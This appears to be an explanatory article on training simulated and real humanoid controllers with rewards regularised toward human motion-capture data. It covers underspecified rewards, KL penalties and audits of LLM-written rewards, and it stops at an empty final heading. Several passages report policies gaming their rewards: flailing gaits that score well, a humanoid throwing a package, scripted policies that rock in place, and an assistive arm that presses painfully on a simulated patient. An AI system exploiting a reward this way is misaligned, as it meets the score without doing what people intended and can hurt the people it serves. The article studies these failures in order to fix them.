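# Regularising toward human motion data: when it repairs an underspecified reward and when it adds human bias

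## Simulated humanoids, rewards and recorded human movement

Regularisation toward human motion data is a method for training controllers for humanoid bodies, both animated characters in physics simulators and real robots. A designer writes a reward for what the body should achieve, such as moving forward at a given speed, and adds a second term that penalises movement unlike that of recorded people. The designer adds this term because the first usually leaves much of the movement unspecified. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, give the example of a tennis return. A designer can reward where the ball lands, but that reward does not specify the approach, the preparation of the swing or the follow-through.

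Regularising toward human motion data has long been used in computer animation and is now common in robotics. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) calls motion priors, learned models that score how typical a movement is, "a central component" of humanoid control.

### The body and its controller

A simulated humanoid is a set of rigid segments connected by joints, inside a program that computes how masses move under gravity, contact and applied force. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses a well-documented humanoid with 24 segments, 23 of which have motors.

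This body's state consists of 358 numbers: 70 for the positions of its segments, 144 for their rotations, and 144 for their linear and angular velocities. Tirinzoni and colleagues express all of them relative to the body's own position and facing direction, so the controller has information about the body's limbs but not its surroundings.

The controller acts by setting targets for the joints. Each action is a list of 69 numbers, three for each motorised segment, and each number is an angle toward which a joint should turn. A simple rule called a proportional-derivative (PD) controller then converts the target into a turning force, or torque:

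torque = k₁ × (target angle − current angle) − k₂ × (current speed of rotation)

The joint behaves much like a damped spring whose resting point the controller keeps moving. The physics simulation runs at 450 steps a second and the controller sets new targets 30 times a second, so each target lasts fifteen steps. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) also used 30 decisions a second in *DeepMimic*, an influential paper on character animation, while Cheng and colleagues ran their controllers at 50 on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, used a body with 56 controllable joint angles and had the controller set torques directly.

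Tirinzoni and colleagues also limited their humanoid's joint range and torque to keep its movements physically plausible. They note that these limits do not prevent unnatural behaviour. A simulator rules out only impossible movements, which leaves many that a human body can make but people rarely do.

### Policy, reward and return

The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(a | s) over actions a given the state s, and in practice it is a neural network. A standard training task is to move forward at a set speed, which is 1.25 metres per second in the walking task of LocoMuJoCo's *Torque Humanoid* benchmark environment.

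After each action the simulator returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. In Tirinzoni and colleagues' version, the reward lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the upper body's horizontal speed is in a narrow band around the target, the direction is right and the head is above a certain height. A further term penalises large control actions. No term measures how the arms swing or the feet land.

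The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 decisions from now, a little over three seconds, counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. For evaluation, Tirinzoni and colleagues drop the discount and sum the rewards over 300 decisions, or ten seconds, so the highest possible score is 300. If the reward is simplified to 1 inside the speed band and 0 outside it, a policy that takes one second to reach the right speed scores 270 if it then holds that speed, and 90 if it falls over at the four-second mark.

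Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The policy starts out roughly random, the simulator runs a very large number of episodes, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network. The family of algorithms that Peng and colleagues used makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than expected and less likely otherwise. The designer's idea of walking affects this procedure only through the reward.

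### What a motion recording contains

Motion capture is another source of information about walking. In optical motion capture, a performer wears small markers, and cameras around the room record each marker's position many times a second. Laboratories long used different marker layouts and skeletons, which made their recordings hard to combine.

*AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) solved this for a large share of the public recordings. It converted 15 datasets, with layouts of 37 to 91 markers, to one body model, SMPL, a flexible human surface over a skeleton of joints. The first of two conversion stages uses twelve random frames of a performer to estimate that person's body shape and exactly where the markers sat. The second holds both constant and finds the pose in each frame that best fits the marker positions, with a smoothness term to suppress jitter. Each frame of the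 finished collection contains sixteen numbers for body shape, eight for the movement of soft tissue, and the rotations of the joints, including those of the hands.

Much of the work on simulated humanoids uses AMASS, which at publication contained 42 hours of movement from 346 people in 11,451 clips. Mahmood and colleagues invite other laboratories to contribute more. The *AMASS* poster lists a later count of 440 subjects and 13,195 clips. Three of the source datasets supply about two thirds of the recorded time. Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the clips in which people handle or step on objects, along with some others, and kept about 29 hours for training and three for testing. The clips range from a few seconds of walking to several minutes of dancing or housework.

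Such a recording contains no forces. As *GroundLink* (2023) points out, most motion capture datasets cover only the geometry of movement, and recording the push of the feet against the ground takes force plates in the laboratory floor. Joint torques are harder still to obtain, because no instrument measures them directly. Researchers compute them by inverse dynamics, working backward from the movement and the ground forces to the torques that would have produced it. *ForceBody* (Kwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable the results are by adding random errors of about 1.6 degrees, a realistic level of noise, to the recorded joint angles and recomputing the torques 1,000 times for every frame. The spread of the answers was typically half as large as the torque itself in running and 92 per cent as large in walking. The *ForceBody* dataset is also narrow, since walking and running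 make up 93.5 per cent of its trials.

Recordings also contain no actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues call their clips "action-free". The clips give body positions and orientations, and the team had to estimate even the velocities from the differences between successive frames. A policy learning to walk therefore has no recorded actions to copy. As Peng and colleagues note, it has to find out in the simulator which actions produce the recorded poses.

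Finally, motion clips do not record the performer's purpose. A clip of someone slowing down and turning left does not show whether that person was avoiding a chair, following an instruction or running out of floor. Tirinzoni and colleagues caution that their clips do not in general come from "purposeful" behaviour. Anyone who uses such a clip as guidance on how to perform a task is making an assumption about purpose that the data cannot confirm.

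### Retargeting

Retargeting converts poses recorded from one person into poses for a body with different proportions or joints. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) lists differences between people and humanoid robots in bone length, range of joint motion, joint arrangement, body shape, mass distribution and motors. If the joint rotations are copied across unchanged, the robot floats above the floor or sinks its feet into it, and its hands and feet drift from where they should be, as *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) also reports.

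Araújo and colleagues use a more careful conversion. A user pairs the main body parts of the human with those of the robot, and the program rotates the human parts so that the two bodies line up in a resting pose. It then scales the human positions, using different factors for different parts of the body. Finally, it runs two rounds of optimisation to find the robot joint angles that come closest to the scaled positions and orientations.

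Motion converted to a humanoid's body still contains errors. Araújo and colleagues converted 21 clips for the Unitree G1 with several methods and trained policies to follow the results. The policies could follow most of the clips, but feet that passed through the floor, limbs that passed through each other and sudden jumps in velocity made some movements difficult to learn and a few impossible. A humanoid built on the SMPL skeleton, like that of Tirinzoni and colleagues, needs less conversion because AMASS already stores its poses in that form. But the humanoid has one neutral build, while the hundreds of performers had different builds, and some AMASS clips contain flickering joints or overlapping body parts. The "human movement" that policies are compared with is therefore an estimate of what people did, and it includes some processing artefacts.

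### Regularisers and the KL divergence

A regulariser is a term added to an objective that penalises distance from some reference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an example from curve fitting. When a polynomial of very high order is fitted to points on a straight line, countless wiggly curves pass through every point, and so does the line. Adding a penalty that grows with the order of each term selects the line, because it fits as well as the others and has the smallest penalty. If the points followed a curve instead, the polynomial could still bend to fit them, but it would incur a larger penalty.

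For a humanoid the corresponding objective is

return for the task − α × (distance of the policy's movement from the motion data)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The recordings have no influence when α is zero, and the task has almost none when α is very large.

"Distance" here needs a definition, since the comparison is between two whole patterns of behaviour. The usual approach treats each as a probability distribution, recording how often each kind of posture or movement occurs, and measures the gap with a divergence: a number that is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

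KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q, averaged over outcomes drawn from P.

Suppose recorded walkers swing their arms in 90 per cent of frames and hold them still in 10 per cent, while a policy does each half the time. The divergence, with the policy as P and the data as Q, is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the policy moves to 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence drops to about 0.04, and at 90 and 10 per cent it is zero.

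Unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. Tirinzoni and colleagues put the policy first. In that order, a policy that swings its arms all the time and drops the rarer habit entirely has a divergence of only 0.11, while one that spends even a little time on a movement absent from the data has an infinite divergence. In practice nobody can compute such a sum over states of 358 numbers, so the training methods rely on estimates of it.

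### Two senses of "bias"

The word "bias" has two meanings in machine learning, and both apply to this method. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) traces the older meaning to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Infinitely many functions match any finite set of examples, so a learning system needs some preference among them, called an inductive bias, before it can generalise. Wilson's penalty on high-order terms is a mild inductive bias because it favours some solutions over others that fit equally well but forbids none.

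In the other sense, a bias is an unwanted skew that a system picks up from its data. The skew may already have existed in the world the data came from, which Hellström and colleagues call historical bias, or it may come from collecting too much of one thing and too little of another, which is sampling bias. In one of their examples, every snowmobile in a set of photographs stands in snow. A program trained on them may come to rely on the snow and then do badly with a snowmobile indoors.

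A penalty for departing from human motion data is a bias in Mitchell's sense by design, because it ranks policies that the task reward leaves level. But the ranking comes from recordings of particular people, and their habits come with it. An inherited bias, for a humanoid, is a feature of its behaviour that comes from the motion data and that neither the task nor the designer's wishes call for. (Hellström and colleagues use the same phrase more narrowly, for errors that one learned system picks up from the output of another.)

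Tirinzoni and colleagues write that their regulariser compensates for underspecified rewards, under which clearly different behaviours score about equally well, by "capturing human-like biases". The same preference for familiar movement can produce what the designer wanted or only what the recorded people happened to do, depending on how well the habits in the data match preferences the designer left out of the reward.

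## Why a hand-written reward leaves behaviour open

A reward for walking at a set speed rules out standing still, falling over and going the wrong way, but it allows any gait that keeps the right speed, including walking on tiptoe, with a limp or with both arms overhead. Training still has to produce one particular gait, so something other than the reward determines which one.

### The near-optimal set

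A policy is near-optimal if its return falls within a small margin of the best achievable return. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use a condition of this form:

return of the policy ≥ c × best achievable return

Here c is a number between 0 and 1, and the near-optimal set contains every policy that meets the condition. In Tirinzoni and colleagues' walking task, where the highest possible score is 300, setting c to 0.9 includes every policy that scores at least 270. A policy that holds the right speed while waving its arms belongs to the set if the control effort of waving lowers its score by no more than 30 points.

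Zahavy and colleagues built a method to explore this set. They trained ten policies together to make a simple two-legged body stand. Nine also received a bonus for visiting states unlike those of the most similar other policy, and an automatic weight shifted each of them back toward the task whenever its return dropped below the 0.9 margin. The tenth trained on the task reward alone, and its return served as the estimate of the best return. The resulting policies stood on both legs, stood on either leg with the other lifted forward or backward, spread their legs, or stamped. Loosening the margin made the policies more varied.

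A humanoid can vary its movement far more. The controller for Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid outputs 69 numbers at each decision, or 20,700 over a ten-second episode, while forward speed is a single number computed from the whole body. The body has to stay upright and push itself along, which rules out much of this variation. But these requirements mainly constrain the legs and trunk, and even there step length, knee bend and posture can vary.

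Most rewards contain a small penalty for effort, which might seem to exclude pointless movement. An early humanoid reward shows how little it excludes. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, used

reward = min(v, 4) − 0.005 × (v² + w²) − 0.05 × y² − 0.02 × (sum of squared control signals) + 0.02

where v is forward speed in metres per second, w is sideways speed, y is the distance from the centre of the track, and the last 0.02 is a bonus for not having fallen. A humanoid running straight down the middle at 4 metres per second collects 3.94 per step before the cost of effort. If it also drives five of its 21 motors with a needless signal of 0.5, it loses 0.02 × 5 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 0.6 per cent. It can flail for the whole episode and stay near-optimal, so long as the flailing does not slow it down.

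A more realistic body does not help. In *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence*, Zuo, He and colleagues (2023) built a model of the human body with 206 joints and 700 muscle-tendon units, in which many different patterns of muscle activity can produce the same movement. With a plain reward for forward velocity, their policy scored well but its gait was "very unnatural", so they turned to motion capture instead.

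### Harmless ties, unstated wishes and wrong rankings

Some of this openness is harmless. For example, a humanoid can start walking with either foot. If the body and the reward are symmetric, any gait has the same return as its mirror image, and few designers mind which one they get.

A designer may prefer one of several behaviours that earn similar rewards but never write that preference into the reward. Someone who rewards a simulated dog for standing presumably pictures four feet on the ground. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021), a dog trained with a bonus for variety learned several ways of standing on three legs and still earned a high reward. The reward differed little between these stances and the ordinary one, although most people would see a clear difference.

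A reward can also rank the wrong behaviour highest. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that has to deliver a package and may throw it if the reward depends mainly on the package reaching the target. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with 30 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99. A throw that lands after two seconds is then worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and a careful push that takes eight seconds is worth 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 0.09. Careful pushing is therefore far outside the near-optimal set, so no rule for choosing among near-optimal policies would select it.

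Both kinds of tie, the choice of first foot and the three-legged dog, are cases of underspecification, but only the dog needs a repair. The package reward is misspecified. In practice, the distinction between underspecified and misspecified rewards is not always sharp. A flailing gait might score half a per cent above a calm one, which is strictly a wrong ranking. But such a small difference has little influence on what training finds, and a mild preference for calm movement is enough to reverse it.

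### What settles the choice instead

Heess and colleagues, at DeepMind, encountered these ties early. To test whether a simple reward for forward progress could produce complex movement if the terrain was varied enough, they trained three bodies on courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. A two-legged walker confined to a plane and a four-legged body learned much the same skills each time, but the humanoid often learned a very different gait when only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training) changed. Some of the differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggests that those policies had got stuck at a poor solution. Others came with no difference in performance. The team wrote that the humanoid was "prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification".

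The learning algorithm affects the resulting behaviour, as the seed does. *FastTD3* (2025) introduces a fast algorithm of the same name that reuses earlier simulation data. The paper reports that a reward for the Unitree G1 robot produced a natural walk with PPO, the standard algorithm in the field, but arm movements too abrupt for the real machine with FastTD3. The paper's explanation is that people had tuned the existing rewards while using PPO. If so, part of what made the walk look natural came from PPO rather than the reward. The simulated dog's behaviour is consistent with this, since without the bonus for variety it stood on four legs in every run. A reward can look adequate simply because one algorithm tends to find near-optimal behaviours that people like.

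The task can also narrow the set of behaviours that score well. Heess and colleagues argued that varied and difficult terrain widens the performance gap between good and bad ways of moving, and for each terrain they obtained several humanoids with pleasing gaits, alongside less appealing ones. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) shows that reward alone can produce realistic motion. Its policies learned to cover about 100 metres in 10 seconds with no motion data. This is plausibly because a body has few ways to move near its top speed but many ways to walk. The gait still depended on the algorithm. PPO settled on shorter strides and covered only about 60 metres, but this was because it failed to find the best policy, not because the two gaits earned equal reward.

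### The HumanoidBench audit

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, mainly compares systems in which a language model writes the reward function. It also includes a small human study that directly checks whether high-scoring humanoids behave as intended. The paper's humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, come from HumanoidBench, a public benchmark with its own hand-written "reference" reward. For walking, this reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and low control effort.

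Two raters watched clips without knowing which system had produced them. They scored completion (whether the policy achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected) on five-point scales. Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters gave all nine 2 or below for naturalness. The published examples of walking and crawling show frantic flailing.

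The nine policies alone cannot show how much of the flailing to attribute to the reference reward. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, so the raters found almost everything they saw unnatural, whatever its score. The policies also trained on rewards written by a language model, not on the reference reward itself. They used FastTD3, the algorithm that had already produced abrupt arm movements under a reward tuned for PPO.

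The researchers also scripted two policies without any learning, and both reached a comparable reference reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. These policies are better evidence because quirks of training cannot explain their behaviour. The hopping policy shows that the reward leaves the manner of movement open. The rocking policy shows a more serious problem, because a humanoid that stays in place has not done the task.

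The two raters ranked clips similarly for completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across 24 shared clips (1 would be an identical order), but only moderately so for naturalness, with 0.54 across 17. Both figures pool humanoids with robot arms. The raters agreed almost unanimously on the naturalness of humanoids and marked every one of those ratings as high-confidence, but they were much less sure about robot arms. Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study. This probably matters little when rating a humanoid that hops backwards, but it would matter a great deal when judging which of two decent walks looks better.

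The most alarming case in the audit comes from Assistax, a benchmark for assistive robots, where a policy learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch with a robot arm. It scored well on the reference reward but poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for patient preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. As the paper notes, video is little help because contact force is hard to see. Motion recordings have the same limitation, so a policy could closely match recorded movement and still press far too hard.

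### Penalties added by hand

The usual repair is to watch the trained policy, identify what looks wrong, add a penalty for it and train again. A typical result is the reward for legged robots that Rudin and colleagues published in 2021. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) used it as the baseline for a robot dog and list it in full in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Two of its terms describe the task of following a commanded speed and turning rate, and the other thirteen concern style.

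| Concern | Terms | What they discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | Vertical speed; rolling and pitching; tilt | Bouncing, wobbling, leaning |
| Effort and smoothness | Torque; joint acceleration; change between successive actions | Straining, jerking, trembling |
| Limits of the machine | Lower joint limits; upper joint limits; torque limits | Poses and forces that a real robot cannot sustain |
| Contact | Collisions of parts other than the feet; contact forces above a cap | Scraping along the ground, stamping |
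| Early ending | A penalty when the episode terminates | Gaining speed at the price of a fall |
| Steps | A reward for time that each foot spends in the air | Rapid shuffling |

Each term has its own weight, from 10 for the joint limits down to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. The range is this wide partly because the terms measure quantities in different units. A designer cannot tell from the weights which term will dominate.

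Rewards for humanoids tend to need more terms. The walking reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has seventeen, and only two, for forward speed and a straight path, describe the task. Others cover stride length, foot slip, soft landing, body height and arm posture. By the end of training, the term for symmetric leg movement has the same weight as the one for forward speed. The arm term measures distance from a posture the designer picked, which makes it a crude substitute for data on how people hold their arms.

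Such a list is never complete, because each term is there to prevent a failure that somebody has already noticed. None of the thirteen terms in the table concerns arms or symmetry. New circumstances also bring new failures. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports a degenerate behaviour that appeared when the humanoid was commanded to walk backwards, but not forwards or sideways. The paper adds a term for that case, which nobody who had tested only forward walking would have known to include.

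Penalties can also be too strong. *FastTD3* strengthened the penalty terms to calm the arm motion under the new algorithm, and the gait became smoother. With the same stronger penalties, PPO learned slowly and ended with a walk too slow to use on the robot. The designers wanted the same behaviour in both experiments, but each algorithm needed its own weights.

Designers therefore spend much of their effort on tuning. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune and the training brittle. Trying every combination of three values for each of thirteen weights would take about 1.6 million training runs. Even at 15 minutes per run, the speed that Seo and colleagues reached on a single graphics processor, the full search would take 45 years. Designers instead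 change a few weights at a time and look at the result, and they often have to start again for another robot or skill.

Seo and colleagues responded by using fewer terms. With eight weights, the same search takes 68 days on one processor, which makes a partial search practical. Their walking reward has fewer than ten terms: following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting the feet, staying near a default pose, keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed, not falling, keeping the torso upright and changing actions smoothly. They report robust and natural walking on two different humanoid robots.

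This is good evidence that a short list can be enough for walking, although "natural" is the team's own description, not the result of a rater study. The team also specified some of the behaviour outside the reward. Training included a technique that encourages a symmetric gait, episodes ended whenever the torso or another part besides the feet touched the ground, and the penalties grew stronger as the policy learned to stay up longer. For dancing and lifting boxes, Seo and colleagues trained the robot to follow recorded human motion instead of specifying the style by hand.

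### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of the reward writing, but the rewards they write can still leave behaviour open. The common method comes from Eureka, a 2023 system. Given a task description and the simulator's code, a language model writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and gives the model training statistics so it can write a better batch.

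The resulting rewards often produce higher success rates than human-written ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two on four HumanoidBench tasks in which the humanoid handles objects or opens a door. The benchmark's detailed hand-written rewards led to success in only 8 per cent of episodes. Eureka's rewards did much better, but on the package task the humanoid threw the package instead of pushing it. Training statistics do not distinguish throwing from pushing if both get the package to the target.

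Lee and colleagues therefore built a system that also shows videos of the trained policy to a vision-language model, which reports what went wrong at each step. They scored alignment with the written instruction from 0 to 1. The average over the four tasks was 0.25 for the hand-written rewards, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.70 for their system. Their system's success rate was 42 per cent, slightly below Eureka's.

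With an early version of the reward, the humanoid already succeeded at the package task every time, but alignment was only 0.30 because it leaned on the box with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that moving the box counted only while both hands touched it. After further rounds, alignment reached 0.68.

That is an improvement, but it works much like adding penalties by hand, because it adds a condition to the reward after an observer notices something going wrong. Here the observer is a vision-language model, and Lee and colleagues used another one to judge alignment. *A Bird's-Eye View* gives a reason for caution about such judges. On policies with high benchmark scores, its model judge's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters, although the sample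 was small.

The same audit used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5, to write every reward for Eureka, for Lee and colleagues' system and for several others. None of these systems consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on HumanoidBench or Assistax. Most of the rewards were weighted sums of terms, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, as human designers do. The paper attributes the shortfall to the task descriptions, which usually state the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it. A language model can guess the missing preferences, but the benchmark score doesn't show whether it guessed correctly.

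The audit predicts that stronger systems will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Nobody has tested this, and the sprinting experiments suggest the opposite for one task, since the algorithms that optimised the reward best also produced the most athletic gaits. The prediction is more plausible for tasks like walking, where a policy can improve its score without moving more naturally.

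## How a penalty for unfamiliar movement selects among behaviours

A penalty for departing from recorded movement settles choices that the reward leaves open, without the designer having to list them. When the penalty is a KL divergence over whole movements, a short calculation gives how often each behaviour should occur. The only facts required about a behaviour are how common it is in the data and how much return it earns.

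### The objective and its optimum

Let a trajectory τ be everything the body does in one episode. Write R(τ) for its return, p(τ) for its probability under the motion data and q(τ) for its probability under the policy. The objective is the expected return minus α times the divergence of the policy from the data:

J(q) = Σ q(τ) R(τ) − α Σ q(τ) ln( q(τ) / p(τ) )

Both sums run over the same trajectories with the same weights, so they can be merged. Since R(τ) equals α ln exp(R(τ)/α),

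J(q) = −α Σ q(τ) ln( q(τ) / [p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α)] )

The terms in square brackets are positive but do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, q*:

q*(τ) = p(τ) × exp(R(τ)/α) / Z

In terms of q*, the objective becomes

J(q) = α ln Z − α KL(q‖q*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so the best possible policy is q*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof for general rewards, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the result for whole trajectories.

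The probability of each movement is therefore proportional to its frequency in the data multiplied by an exponential function of its return. Adding a constant to every return changes nothing, because dividing by Z cancels it. Doubling every return has the same effect as halving α, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for q* has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, develop this reading for language models, where a trajectory is a piece of text and p is the model before fine-tuning. They introduce an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this behaviour is optimal", and let its probability for a given trajectory be exp(R(τ)/α). (Shifting all returns to zero or below keeps this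 number from exceeding 1.) Bayes' rule then gives

P(τ | optimal) = p(τ) × exp(R(τ)/α) / P(optimal)

which is q*. For a humanoid, the prior p describes how people move. The posterior q* describes how they were probably moving, if all one learned was that they scored well on the task. The strength of the penalty determines how seriously to take that evidence. With a strong penalty, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, the update is modest.

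The analogy with language models is imperfect because a language model generates every word of its text, while a humanoid's policy outputs only actions and the simulator produces the rest of the trajectory. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that the inference is exact when the dynamics are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result). If the dynamics are random, Bayes' rule also makes lucky chance events more probable, which no policy can do.

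Suppose α is 0.1 and the data contain a safe run and a risky leap equally often. The run always returns 0.8. The leap returns 1.2 if the landing holds, which happens one time in five, and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 0.24. Yet a plain Bayesian update gives the leap a weight of about 0.2 × e¹² against e⁸ for the run, which makes the leap eleven times as probable. Levine calls such behaviour risk-seeking. Holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change corrects this. The objective is then J as defined above, and the policy comes as close to q* as the dynamics allow.

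Physics simulators are normally deterministic, so the formula is a good guide for simulated humanoids. It is less exact when designers add random pushes or vary the friction to make a controller robust. It also assumes that the body can perform the movements in the data. If p assigns probability to processing errors, such as feet below the floor, the policy cannot reproduce them.

The starting point differs too. Fine-tuning usually begins with a policy equal to p, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance from p. Stopping early can't replace the penalty for a humanoid whose policy starts out random, because that policy begins far from the human data and has to learn human movement and the task together.

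### Strong and weak penalties

When α is very large, exp(R/α) is close to 1 for every trajectory, so q* is close to p. As α shrinks, probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest return.

When the penalty's weight is exactly zero and several behaviours share the highest return, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is repeating just one forever. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that policies trained on return alone routinely collapse onto a few of many comparable outcomes because of the objective itself, and that poor exploration doesn't fully explain the collapse.

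A very small α behaves differently from zero. For rewards that are either 1 or 0, Dymetman proves that as α approaches zero, q* approaches the data restricted to the successful outcomes, which keep their relative frequencies. In principle, then, any penalty, however small, breaks an exact tie. But the preferred mixture's advantage in J shrinks in proportion to α, so when α is tiny, the ordinary noise of training could easily hide it.

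A limited policy may also be unable to represent q*. Dymetman illustrates this with the 27 possible three-symbol sequences. The nine whose first and last symbols match are correct, but the policy chooses the third symbol without access to the first. With α at 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97 per cent of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences. With α at 0.1, the best one put 97 per cent on a single correct sequence. Another policy with the same limitation came much closer to the ideal mixture, but it made more errors, so it scored lower on the objective.

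Humanoid policies have a comparable limitation. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that a policy is often Gaussian in its actions, so its choices in any given state cluster around a single value. Such a policy cannot easily start moving forward most of the time and backward occasionally from the same state.

### The price of unfamiliarity

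To compare a familiar behaviour A with an unfamiliar behaviour B, divide their probabilities under q*. Z cancels:

q*(B) / q*(A) = [ p(B) / p(A) ] × exp( (R(B) − R(A)) / α )

B is the more probable of the two when

R(B) − R(A) > α ln( p(A) / p(B) )

The left side is the gain in return, and the right side is the penalty for being unfamiliar. A and B can be families of trajectories, such as all forward runs, as long as the trajectories in each family earn about the same return. The same condition applies to a policy that always produces one behaviour x, for which the objective is R(x) − α ln(1/p(x)).

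The extra return needed to offset rarity grows slowly. Each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3α, so a behaviour a million times rarer than A needs about 13.8α more return than A. Any behaviour with a probability above zero in the data can therefore win if its return is high enough. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a related result for language-model training in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Once the gap between the best and second-best reward, divided by the penalty strength, passes a finite threshold, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy.

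When the returns are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two behaviours keep the ratio they had in the data. Weakening the penalty then does not make the rarer behaviour any more likely relative to the other. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, identify this as one reason language models lose variety in training. Many correct answers earn the same reward, and the one that was most common before training stays most common.

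### Four ways to move fast

Suppose the task is to move fast, and a dataset contains forward running with probability 0.90, backward running with 0.05, sideways running with 0.049 and an odd gait with 0.001.

If all four earn a return of 1.0, q* equals the data at every value of α, and the humanoid runs forward in 90 per cent of episodes. A designer who wanted forward running will probably regard the reward as adequate. If the designer wanted backward running but did not specify it, the humanoid runs backward only 5 per cent of the time, and changing α will not help. A policy that can converge on only one gait will converge on forward running, so this designer will never get backward running.

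If the odd gait returns 1.2 while the others still return 1.0, it overtakes forward running when the extra 0.2 exceeds α ln(0.90/0.001), or about 6.8α. This happens when α is below about 0.029.

| α | Forward | Backward | Sideways | Odd gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 89.4% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 85.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.03 | 50.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
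| 0.02 | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 95.7% |

As α falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the odd gait goes from rare to almost the only behaviour, so a modest adjustment can make the humanoid move very differently. Backward running doesn't become more common relative to forward running, because the two still earn the same return.

The table also assumes that training finds the optimum. *SAGE* (2026) points out that under such a penalty a rewarded but rare behaviour gains only in proportion to its initial probability. At α = 0.1 the reward raises the odds of the odd gait more than sevenfold, but the gait still appears in fewer than one episode in a hundred, so training has little chance to refine it.

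The designer who wanted backward running can add a bonus for it to the reward. A bonus of α ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9α, makes backward running as common as forward running, and a bonus of about 5.1α raises it to 90 per cent of episodes. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a similar method for language models, which raises the reward of good but rare outputs until they are as probable as a good common one. This requires a person or an automatic check to recognise which rare behaviours are good.

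The right value of α also depends on the task. Suppose the reward is 1 for one chosen gait and 0 for everything else, and α is fixed at 0.2. The humanoid then uses the chosen gait in 99.9 per cent of episodes if that gait is forward running, 89 per cent if it is backward running and 13 per cent if it is the odd gait. Dymetman suggests specifying the success rate and calculating α from it, which requires an estimate of how often the prior already succeeds. With a single α, a controller that has to perform many tasks will reliably do the familiar ones but often do something else when given an unfamiliar one.

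### Exploits and discoveries

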